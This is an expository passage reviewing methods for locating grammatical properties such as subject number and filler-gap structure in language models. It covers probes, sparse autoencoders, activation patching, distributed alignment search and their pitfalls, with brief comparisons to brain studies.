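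The reason is regularisation, a penalty on large weights like the one in ridge regression. Suppose two units carry exactly the same signal s, and the probe is trained so that w₁s + w₂s = s. Any weights that add up to 1 satisfy this, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. A squared penalty, w₁² + w₂², is smallest when both weights are 0.5. An absolute penalty, |w₁| + |w₂|, is the same for every split with no negative weights. If the second unit's signal is just 10% stronger, the absolute penalty puts a weight of 0.91 on that unit and nothing on the first. From the same activity, an experimenter using the squared penalty would report a shared code, while one using the absolute penalty would report a single number unit. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties, which is a reasonable compromise, but the ranking then depends on the balance between them.

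A probe can also give large weights to units that carry no information about the property. Suppose unit A's activity is the sum of a number signal and a tense signal, and unit B's activity is the tense signal alone, which varies independently of number. The readout A − B recovers number perfectly. B's weight is as large as A's because subtracting B removes tense from A, even though B alone carries no information about number.

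Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticise the common practice of evaluating a ranking of units with the same probe that produced it. If the top ten units from one method give 85% accuracy and those from another give 80%, the first method may have found better units or may just have a better classifier. Testing both rankings with the same classifier distinguishes between these explanations. Antverg and Belinkov also introduced a method that needs no probe and ranks units by how much their average activation differs between values of the property. In the example above, it would select A and ignore B.

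They also found that the units most useful for reading a property are not necessarily those the model uses, which bears more directly on the search for grammar units. In the LSTM, for example, a probe trained on short sentences could read the subject's number from the many units that track the latest noun. It might give little weight to unit 776, the plural unit, which the network needs when a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb.

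## Do learned sparse features isolate grammar better than single units?

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has chosen and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from a model's activity without labels, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. If a feature tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, it can't have learned this from labels, which is a common objection to probes. But the SAE training objective favours some kinds of features over others, which can create apparent grammatical units or hide real ones.

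### Three properties in two units

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to deal with superposition. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains that this problem arises because a language model represents more properties than it has directions, so the properties have to overlap.

Suppose a model has only two units but has to record whether a sentence has a plural subject, is in the past tense, and is a question. It can give each property an arrow, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

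plural = (1, 0), past = (−0.5, 0.87), question = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activity is the sum of the vectors for the properties that are present. To read a property, a later layer multiplies the activity by that property's vector, unit by unit, then adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero.

| Properties present | Activity | Plural | Past | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
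| Plural and past | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is perfect when one property is present. When two are present, it identifies both at half strength, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when few of the overlapping properties are present at once. It can also make single units hard to interpret. For example, the first unit's activation rises for plurals and falls for both past tense and questions, although the model distinguishes the three properties.

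Overlapping directions suit topics because most topics rarely come up. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, mention a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Grammatical number matters in nearly every sentence, so overlap would cause constant interference. A model would do better to give number a direction nearly at right angles to those of other common properties. Number is therefore a less obvious target for a method designed to find rarely active features.

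### From activity to features and back

An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity h as a sum of a few arrows. An encoder first computes a strength for every feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activity from those strengths:

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

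Each column of W_dec is one feature's arrow. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. The arrows have a fixed length of 1, since the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token.

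One layer of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 units, while the SAEs that researchers commonly use with it have about 16,000 or 32,000 features. Typically only a few dozen of these features are active at once.

SAEs can't show whether a code is local or distributed over units. Their loss depends only on lengths and distances, which stay the same when the activity is rotated or reflected. In the first section's two-neuron example, rotating and reflecting code 1 gives code 2, and the same transformation turns the best SAE for code 1 into the best SAE for code 2. An SAE would therefore find the same features, at the same strengths, whether one neuron or both encoded number. A clean number feature shows that one direction carries number, but that direction may involve thousands of units.

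### Plural features in three models

Solinsky and Pakhomov conducted the most detailed SAE study of a single grammatical property. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters, and checked some of the findings in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of their sentences came from work by Marks and colleagues on feature circuits, the networks of features that together produce a behaviour. Each sentence had a partner that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees".

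They first looked for features whose strengths hardly overlapped between singular and plural sentences. They then tested whether each feature affected the choice of verb. In a plural sentence, they set the feature at the subject noun to its value in the singular partner, and computed

effect = (B_changed − B_plural) / (B_singular − B_plural),

where B is the model's preference for singular verb forms. An effect of 1 means that changing this one feature makes the model treat the plural subject as singular. They also did the reverse, moving singular subjects towards plural. B combines hundreds of verb pairs, because a single pair can mislead. A feature that favours "is" over "has", for example, may have to do with the verb form that comes next ("is eating", "has eaten") and not with number.

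These are the results for each model's strongest feature in its word embeddings, in sentences like the one about the dog:

| Model | Plural subject made singular | Singular subject made plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

A single learned direction can carry about half or more of the difference between a singular and a plural subject. This is a stronger result than most probes offer because the model's choice of verb changes.

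In Pythia, when other words separate the subject from the verb, the subject's number reaches the verb by two routes. Attention heads copy it from the noun to the last word before the verb, both directly and through the word right after the noun, such as "that". The second route leads to a plural-verb feature that the model uses only when subject and verb are separated. The plural unit in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM was also needed only for long-distance agreement, so two very different kinds of network seem to handle long-distance agreement separately from agreement between adjacent words.

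This route also explains a common error, in which an inner verb takes the number of the outer subject. When the outer subject is plural, the long-distance feature is active throughout the clause that follows. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular to match "mother", but the plural information from "boys" is also active there. Removing the feature at that point made the model favour singular verbs more strongly. The LSTM made the same kind of error. In Pythia, a plural outer noun interfered more than a singular one, and Bock and Miller found a similar asymmetry in people who completed phrases like "The key to the cabinets".

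Even if changing a feature changes the verb, the model may not normally use that feature to choose the verb. When the researchers added another feature at the end of phrases like "The dog that the woman sees", plural verbs reliably became more likely. Without this intervention, however, the feature's strength followed the grammatical number of "woman", not "dog", so the model doesn't use it to make the next verb agree with "dog".

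Solinsky and Pakhomov also report that a common shortcut is unreliable. Researchers often estimate a feature's effect from the gradient, the rate of change that Arora and colleagues used to rank single units, instead of testing every feature in full. For nouns before a phrase like "in the park", this method found three plural features. For nouns inside a relative clause, it found only one of the three, although full tests showed that the other two also had strong effects there. In the larger models, the method missed important features in the embeddings, so Solinsky and Pakhomov had to test every feature there.

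### Is singular just the absence of plural?

Nearly all the noun features that affected agreement were active for plurals. In the embeddings of the three models, only one feature that passed the test was active for singular nouns, and it was in Llama. The researchers conclude that the models mark plural nouns and treat the rest as singular by default.

The SAE could produce this pattern by itself, even if the model represents singular and plural symmetrically. Suppose 30 of every 100 nouns are plural. The SAE will probably need a feature for nouns in any case, and that feature's direction can include "singular" without activating another feature. Adding a feature only for plurals gives 130 activations per 100 nouns, adding one only for singulars gives 170, and adding both gives 200. A rule that rewards having few active features therefore favours a separate feature for the rarer value and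 none for the common one.

The interventions don't settle whether the models mark only plurals and treat singular as the default. If one plural mark made the whole difference, adding it to a singular noun should work about as well as removing it from a plural noun, but in Pythia and Gemma adding it worked much less well. The Italian LSTMs provide better evidence for a singular default, since they drifted towards singular verbs when Lakretz and colleagues removed their most important number units. That result can't be a product of an SAE's sparsity rule, because the experiment didn't use an SAE.

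### Shared grammar, separate scripts

A plural feature is more convincing as abstract grammar if it works across languages. One feature in Pythia raises the probability of English plural verb forms such as "are", "refer" and "exist", and also of the French "sont", the Portuguese "são" and the Italian "hanno". These forms share neither a spelling nor an ending with the English ones. Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) concluded from a larger study that language models share representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages.

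Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to find the opposite. To find units and SAE features associated with one language, they estimated how often each unit was active in each language and computed the entropy of that distribution. A unit active only in Hindi has an entropy of zero. They selected low-entropy units and then changed the text in ways that should matter either little or a lot to an abstract representation of Hindi.

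Writing the same sentences in Latin letters changed most of the selected units. The researchers measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. Similarity between native and romanised text was typically below 0.3 for both single units and SAE features. Values near 0.3 still mean considerable overlap, since two sets of 100 units with that similarity share about 46. Romanised text shared almost no selected units with English. Larger models showed the same separation even though they could translate romanised text fairly well.

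Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap between normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. SAE features were less stable than single units in several languages that use the Latin alphabet, so some features apparently respond to short sequences of words.

These results show that the models identify a language largely by its script. They are weak evidence about how the models represent grammar, because the method selects units that distinguish languages. A feature for plural subjects that was active on 10% of words in every language would have the highest possible entropy, so the search would exclude it. Hindi words in random order are still Hindi, so a unit can identify Hindi without responding to word order.

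The interventions support the same conclusion. Zeroing the Hindi units that had survived shuffling raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 2.79 times its normal value, while zeroing random units raised it to 1.06 times. With the Hindi units zeroed, the model produced text that mixed scripts within words and switched abruptly between languages. A model could fail to stay in Hindi in this way even if its grammar were intact.

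Verma and colleagues did find some evidence of abstraction. The units that stayed the same in both scripts best predicted a language's family, syntax and sound system. They describe their work as complementing that of Brinkmann and colleagues, which seems right, since a model can use some features for a script and others for grammatical concepts that several languages share. The separation by script still matters for anyone looking for grammar with SAEs, because a feature found in one script may not be the one the model uses in another.

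### One model, many possible feature sets

The more serious problem is that the same activity can be divided into features in different ways, and the sparsity rule may favour the wrong one. In code 1 of the two-neuron example, one neuron carries number and the other tense, each as +1 or −1. Because feature strengths can't be negative, an SAE could learn four features: plural, singular, present and past. Each sentence would activate two of them with strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The SAE could instead learn one feature for each combination: plural-present, plural-past, singular-present and singular-past. Each sentence would activate only one of these, with strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ.

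Both sets have four features and reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the combinations incur a smaller penalty. An experimenter using this SAE would report that the network has a "plural past" feature and no feature for number, although one of its two neurons is a perfect number cell. The penalty would create the apparently local code for combinations. In an SAE that instead keeps the two strongest features, both sets do equally well, and the random starting weights could determine which one it learns, so two training runs on the same model could produce different features.

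A related problem is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad property among several narrow features. Narrow features can also absorb a broad one. For example, if the direction for an SAE's "children" feature already includes "plural", the general plural feature can stay off for that word and so seem to detect plurals unreliably.

Pythia's plural features look like a case of splitting. One is active mainly for words for people and groups, like "farmers" and "committees", another for objects, like "lamps" and "buckets", and another for words to do with art, learning and religion. English agreement doesn't depend on these categories. In sentences like the one about the dog, eight embedding features each had an effect of at least 0.20 when the researchers made plural subjects singular. These effects add up to 3.6, although the whole difference between singular and plural is 1, so they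 must overlap, or the model must respond to the features in a strongly nonlinear way. Solinsky and Pakhomov also suspect that their SAEs split features that belong together.

These embedding features came from a Matryoshka SAE, a design meant to reduce splitting. It arranges features in nested sets, and the first and smallest set has to roughly reconstruct the activity by itself. This pushes the early features to be general and leaves the details to later ones. The design did not prevent the split in Pythia, but in Gemma and Llama one plural feature clearly dominated in every kind of sentence. Perhaps larger models represent number more uniformly, or perhaps the method suits them better. Either way, the results from larger models are closer to what a true feature for grammatical number should look like.

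The SAEs explained 80–90% of the variance in nearly all parts of Pythia, but they explained about as much in an untrained version. Patterns in the text are apparently enough to make activity easy to compress, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the model uses the features.

A second comparison went worse for the SAE. The researchers looked for the features that attention heads use to locate the subject. They took one head that carries number from the subject to the last word and removed the SAE's features one at a time. About 11.0% of the removals cut the transfer by more than half, compared with 11.6% for random directions, so the SAE's features were no better than random directions at showing how this head finds the subject. Finding the subject is arguably more syntactic than recognizing that a word like "dogs" is plural, because it depends on the rest of the sentence.

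Simpler methods can also match or outperform SAEs. The AxBench benchmark paper (2025) reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering language models. Arora and colleagues showed for agreement that circuits of single units can be about as small as circuits of SAE features, so compactness alone is no longer a reason to prefer features to units. The plural features still have an advantage that the circuits lack, because one direction with a readable meaning accounts for much of the effect.

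### The same word, a different role

If two SAEs split the same model into different features, those features may also differ in how much they affect the model's output. This is hard to test for grammar because nobody knows which feature of one SAE corresponds to which feature of another. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose an easier case, features that respond to a single word, which they compare to grandmother cells.

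In 178 of the 208 layers tested, removing such a feature lowered the model's score for the feature's word significantly more than removing a comparable feature did. But the feature's importance varied with the family of SAEs (a group that shares a training method). The researchers counted a word as recovered if its rank in the model's predictions after the removal was no more than twice its earlier rank. In Gemma 2 models, the words recovered 62–71% of the time. With LlamaScope SAEs, they recovered 96–98% of the time, which suggests that other features carried the same information.

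The LlamaScope SAEs were trained on Llama-based models, so this difference may come from the models. A better comparison used 627 pairs of features for the same words in the same Gemma models. Features from one family had significantly larger effects on later layers than their counterparts from the other. A test on one layer of Gemma changed only the rule for which features stay active, and the difference went the other way. The rule therefore can't explain the gap between families, but the training data, the number of features or other details of training might.

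Cho and colleagues argue that comparisons of more complex features are probably at least this unstable, though they acknowledge they haven't shown this. The argument is reasonable for grammar. If a feature for one word can be important in one SAE and nearly redundant in another, showing that a "plural subject" feature controls agreement in one SAE doesn't establish how the computation of agreement is divided within the model.

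### Are the features only word detectors?

Another objection is that many features just follow particular words, though how many depends almost entirely on the definition. Cho and colleagues counted only features that respond to one whole word much more strongly than to any other. Only 364 features in GPT-2 Small passed, 91% of them in the first layer. That is 0.12% of the 294,912 features across the model's 12 layers. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides by the number of features in one layer.

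Liu and Deng used a broader definition that also covers groups of related words. They computed which output words each feature makes more likely, using only the weights of the SAE and the model. A feature passed if its top ten words were similar in spelling, close together in the model's embeddings, and affected much more than other words. On average, about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models passed. One of these features makes "your" and its equivalents in several other languages more likely.

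The exact share of a quarter is arbitrary because it depends partly on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set the threshold for each of the three measures at the median of one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features necessarily pass each measure. An eighth would pass all three if the measures were unrelated, and half would if they were identical. The selected features are still real word features, since a language model's judgments of the word groups agreed well with the researchers' classification, and removing the features affected the expected words.

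Neither study shows that the remaining features are grammatical, but both definitions exclude the kind of feature required for grammar. The plural-verb feature in Pythia makes "are", "refer", "exist" and "don" more likely. These words have little spelling in common, so the feature would probably fail the spelling test. Liu and Deng also point out that a feature can change what an attention head attends to without making any particular word more likely. A feature that helps the model match a verb to its subject would work this way, so a list of the words it makes most likely would not reveal it.

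### Predicting brain responses from sparse features

Researchers have begun to use SAE features in encoding models of the brain because these features can have readable labels. Ordinary embeddings often predict brain activity well, but we can't tell from their hundreds or thousands of numbers what the brain is responding to. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) replaced these embeddings with SAE features.

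They used brain scans of eight people who each listened to 200 varied sentences three times. They ran each sentence through Gemma-2-2B and averaged each feature from one middle layer over the sentence's tokens. They also included the average surprisal of the words, which measures how unpredictable they were to the model. For each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, one regression selected a few useful features from the 32,000 available, and a second used them to predict the response to sentences not used in the fit.

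With Matryoshka features, the predictions were about as accurate as with the model's ordinary embeddings, but the researchers also got a short list of features that a person can inspect. An average of 18 features per voxel was enough in the first set of voxels they examined. Some voxels responded more to sentences about emotions and less to descriptions of places, which fits earlier evidence that these voxels respond more strongly to abstract meanings. Others, near a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, responded to content about people.

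In the language network, surprisal alone did relatively well in frontal regions. The SAE features added more in temporal regions than in frontal ones, and nothing significant in the middle frontal gyrus. Frontal regions may still represent syntax, since surprisal partly reflects grammar. Marin Vargas and colleagues reported syntactic information in recordings from the middle frontal gyrus, and a single average of surprisal per sentence could easily miss that information.

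None of the features labeled by Lepori and colleagues describes sentence structure. The closest are a feature for possessive pronouns, such as "his" and "their", and a feature for questions. The pronoun feature was among the features that predicted voxels tuned to people, so it may be useful there because of whom the sentence is about. The question feature brings to mind the question-preferring cell that Lakretz and colleagues found. But the feature's label is "questions about ideas, processes, or existence", so it may reflect content as much as grammar.

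Labels can also be misleading, as with one of the most common features, which is active only on the first token of a sentence. If its strength is always the same, its average over a sentence is one divided by the number of tokens, so a sentence of six tokens gets 0.17 and one of nine gets 0.11. All the sentences had the same number of words, so this average depends on how many words the model split into pieces, and those are mostly rare words. A voxel that follows the feature is therefore probably responding to difficult vocabulary, even though the feature might seem to mark the beginning of a structure.

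The averaging also makes the study a poor test for syntax. A feature for plural nouns would have about the same average in "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinets", because averaging discards where the feature was active. It would also erase the rise and fall of a feature that tracked embedding depth. The scans pool hundreds of thousands of neurons per voxel, and the 200 sentences were chosen for variety, not to separate grammar from meaning.

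The lists of features for individual voxels were not very stable either. When the researchers split the sentences in half, the 15 most frequently chosen features agreed fairly well between the halves, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, but the similarity for a single voxel was only about 0.2. With 32,000 candidates and 200 sentences, many features must predict a voxel about equally well, so small differences determine which ones the regression keeps.

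The first 128 features of the Matryoshka SAE, which are its most general, predicted responses in the language network better than the more than 30,000 others combined. Grammatical features might be among them, since grammatical properties apply to almost any sentence. The labelled ones mostly describe content, such as places, people and emotions, but the researchers describe only a small number of the 828 features that contributed to at least one voxel in the language network. To find out whether any of the others is syntactic, one could measure all 828 on minimal pairs such as "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinets", and then scan people while they listen to the same pairs.

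## Can interventions show that a grammatical code is used?

Lakretz and colleagues silenced two units in an LSTM, and Solinsky and Pakhomov changed the strength of a plural feature in three transformers. Both interventions changed the networks' choice of verb. Recording or decoding activity can't provide this kind of causal evidence. But interventions can also mislead, because they may create the effect that the experimenter attributes to the network.

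### Removing, erasing and copying

Removal replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average. This suits a local code. For a distributed code, an experimenter can erase a direction instead. If w is a direction of length 1, erasure changes the activity h to

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

In code 2 of the first section's two-neuron example, number lies along w = (0.71, 0.71). The activity h is (1.41, 0) for *The keys to the cabinet rattle* and (0, −1.41) for *The key to the cabinet rattles*, so w · h is 1 for the plural sentence and −1 for the singular one. After erasure, both sentences have the activity (0.71, −0.71). No later layer can recover number from this activity, but it still encodes tense.

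Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model to another. The experimenter runs the model on a clean text, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and on a corrupted one, "The key to the cabinet". Each time, the experimenter measures the model's preference for "rattle", which is the score of "rattle" minus the score of "rattles". The experimenter then runs the corrupted text again, but at one place in the network substitutes the activity from the clean run. The patching score is

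(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A score of 0 means that the copied activity made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference. Suppose the preference is 3 for the clean text and −2 for the corrupted one:

| Activity copied from the clean run | Preference for "rattle" | Patching score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| At "keys", early layer | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| At "cabinet", early layer | −2 | 0 |
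| At "keys", late layer | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| At "cabinet", late layer | 2 | 0.8 |
| At every word, any one layer | 3 | 1 |

In this invented model, information about the subject's grammatical number moves from the noun to the last word before the verb somewhere between the two layers. The scores of 0.9 and 0.8 add up to more than 1 because they measure the same information at two points on its route.

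### Readable but not used

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties that probes can read from BERT to test whether the model needs them. Erasing one direction is seldom enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. They therefore trained a linear probe, erased the directions it used, and repeated both steps on what remained until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activity of its last layer. For comparison, they erased the same number of random directions.

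BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any erasure.

| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | After random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Word class, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Word class, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

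Elazar and colleagues gave one of the first broad demonstrations that a probe can find a property the model doesn't use. A probe could find phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did no harm. Erasing word classes did much more harm than erasing random directions. They also conclude that BERT needs dependency links, but the evidence for this is thin. Erasing 738 of the activity's 768 dimensions leaves almost nothing, and random erasure did nearly as much damage.

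The result for phrase boundaries is limited because BERT could see the word it had to predict in this test, and repeating a visible word requires little grammar. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure. Erasing the starts or ends of phrases lowered it by 0.8 or 1.5 points respectively, while random erasure lowered it by less than half a point. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

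Erasing a property can also remove correlated ones, such as a word's position. To check for this, the team gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its final step. With the words visible, this restored accuracy for every property except dependency links, where it reached only 73.8%. So for word classes at least, the labels could make up for what the model had lost.

### Do questions and relative clauses share a mechanism?

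In the embedded question "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before "the man". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") also have fillers and gaps, and in many theories of grammar all three constructions work in much the same way. If a language model also processes them similarly, transferring its activity from a question to a cleft should be able to make it predict a gap there.

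Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this with seven constructions. They wrote pairs of sentences with and without a gap. After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". They then used distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of patching that learns which part of the activity to copy. If s is the activity for the sentence with the gap, b is the activity for the one without, and a is a direction of length 1, the patched activity is

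b + (s · a − b · a) a.

This replaces b's value along a with that of s and leaves the part of b perpendicular to a unchanged. Training adjusts a, but not the model, until the model continues the patched sentence as it would the sentence that supplied the value.

The main test was to train a direction on all but one of the constructions and try it on the one left out. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other used verbs that do or don't take an object, such as "liked" and "ran", so the model again had to choose between "him" and a full stop, but the sentence had no filler.

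The directions had significantly larger effects on the left-out constructions than on either control at every word position tested in single-clause sentences. Results were similar in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The control with verbs shows that the directions do more than make a full stop more likely.

However, the shared mechanism was sensitive to meaning. Transfer was stronger when both sentences had the same kind of filler, either a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). This held even within one construction, although grammarians don't usually consider the difference between people and things relevant to the structure. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes the result as a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally.

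Directions learned from common constructions tended to transfer a little better to other constructions, and directions tended to transfer better to rare constructions than to common ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions occur often enough for the model to learn a robust mechanism, which it reuses for rare ones. Directions transferred well to pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was …"), which occurred only six times in a corpus of 16,622 sentences, but poorly to topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked"), which was equally rare. Directions learned from relative clauses, the most common construction, also transferred poorly to others. The researchers explain both exceptions by how much each construction resembles the others. This account is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis because it rests on only six frequencies and the two exceptions were explained afterwards.

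Transfer from one-clause to two-clause sentences, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", was also patchy. The directions worked until the first verb, where the two kinds of sentence begin to differ, then largely failed until the second verb, where they worked again. If the model had a fully general rule for gaps, we would expect the directions to work in the middle of the sentence too.

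### States that no sentence produces

An intervention can put a network into a state that never occurs naturally. In code 2, suppose an experimenter copies only neuron A's activity from the sentence about one key into the present-tense sentence about several keys. Neuron A goes from 1.41 to 0 while B stays at 0, giving (0, 0), which no sentence produces. In code 1, the same swap gives (−1, +1), the state for an ordinary singular sentence. So swapping single neurons is safe in the local code but not in the distributed one, and an experimenter usually doesn't know which code the network has.

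Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that DAS, sparse autoencoders and patching along an average difference all shift activity away from its natural range. They consider a shift harmless if the unusual part of the activity doesn't affect later layers. But a shift can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The intervention may then produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted, even if the network doesn't normally produce it that way.

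A small example shows how this can happen. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three hidden units. Let its input be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output, which is positive for a plural verb, is

2 × unit 2 + unit 3.

Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and the subject's number normally reaches the output only through unit 3. A singular subject gives (−1, 0, −1) and an output of −1, while a plural subject gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Suppose the experimenter copies the plural sentence's value along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which involves only units 1 and 2, into the singular state. The singular state becomes (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. The patching score is a perfect 1, even though unit 3 still has its singular value.

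One check is to remove the part of the direction that has no influence on the output and repeat the patch. Here that leaves only unit 2, which is 0 in both sentences, so the second patch has no effect, which exposes the illusion. Researchers still disagree about how serious this problem is in practice. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful, and that using parts of the activity the network normally ignores is not a fault in itself.

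Grant and colleagues propose preventing the problem by adding a penalty to DAS training that keeps patched activity close to natural activity. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift without lowering the intervention's accuracy.

Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. As with duplicate number units, removing one attention head may do nothing because another still carries "plural" to the last word. Copying the first head's activity into the sentence about a single key could still reveal that head's role. Patching both from clean to corrupted and from corrupted to clean therefore helps, as does removing parts together as well as separately. But a large network has too many combinations of parts to test them all.

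### Could a flexible enough method find any grammar?

DAS belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. The experimenter writes down a simple algorithm for the task, such as "store the subject's number, then choose the verb". An alignment map translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back. If changing a variable through the map always changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts, the experimenter concludes that the network implements the algorithm. DAS uses a linear map, but causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

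Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an experimenter can match almost any algorithm to almost any network if there is no limit on how complex the map between them can be. Their main assumptions are that each layer's activity identifies the input, that each layer can produce any output if set to the right state, and that the network solves the task. All the grammar could then be in the map, because the map can identify the input sentence from the layer's activity, compute the algorithm's answer after the intervention, and set the layer to a state that produces that answer.

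They also showed that this happens in practice. Their task used texts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a sufficiently complex map, Pythia models matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly even with random weights, before they had learned any English. With linear maps, the match was close only in the fully trained model and improved roughly as the model learned the task.

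An experimenter who responds by allowing only linear maps has to assume that the network encodes the property linearly. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma, because a linear map can miss a nonlinear code, while a good match from a nonlinear map may mean nothing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable nonlinearly, although small networks can do so. This is only weak support for using linear maps, since researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

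A better constraint is to test the map on new material. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map failed when they used different names for training and testing. The learned directions in the study of filler-gap sentences passed a harder test, because they worked on constructions absent from their training.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Two findings from 2026 show that restricting the map to one direction doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) ask whether an experimenter could "discover" that a subject's gender decides the number of its verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a model's activity may well differ between "the man" and "the woman", and some direction in that activity controls the verb's number.

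Suppose a model represents gender as −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and number as −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Then "The man next to the counter" is (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" is (2, −1). If an experimenter copies the second sentence's value into the first along the direction halfway between the two axes, the result is (0, 1), and the model continues with "are". Gender seems to control number, but only because the intervention mixed the two, since the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. Using a restricted class of linear maps, they found such features in pretrained models for both agreement and two-digit addition.

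A direction that worked only in clefts might combine a signal that a filler has appeared, which the model doesn't use, with a separate signal that makes an object less likely. Transfer to other constructions makes this coincidence less likely, because both signals would have to be the same there too. So the study gives good evidence that filler-gap constructions share something in the model's activity, and somewhat weaker evidence that the model uses the learned direction to connect fillers with gaps.

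The size of an effect can also mislead. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks and the source of Boguraev and colleagues' version of DAS. Copying one learned direction had a median of two to three times the effect of copying the entire activity at the same place. A part can have a larger effect than the whole because the effects of perpendicular parts roughly add up, and some can cancel others. If copying everything raises the preference for "rattle" by 5, and copying the learned direction raises it by 12, then copying the rest must lower it by about 7. Standard DAS training rewards larger effects, so it tends to select directions whose effects are partly cancelled by the rest of the activity. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activity, most of the excess disappeared.

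Maps of where a network stores a property are particularly vulnerable. In six small models, DAS indicated an effect at 4,300 of 4,630 places where copying the whole activity had no significant effect. The comparisons between constructions in the filler-gap study should be less affected, because the researchers measured transfer relative to the effect on the training constructions. But their finding of effects at every word position needs to be compared with the results of copying the whole activity.

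Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of copying everything at a given place in the network alongside every effect of copying a learned part. If only copying the learned part has an effect, they advise against concluding that the network uses that place.

### What stimulation and damage can show in people

None of these experiments has a close equivalent in the human brain. Surgeons often map language by applying a small current to the cortex while an awake patient counts or names pictures, and they mark the sites where speech fails. The current affects thousands of cells, along with nerve fibres passing through the area. A stroke usually destroys far more tissue, and the brain may reorganise before anyone tests the patient.

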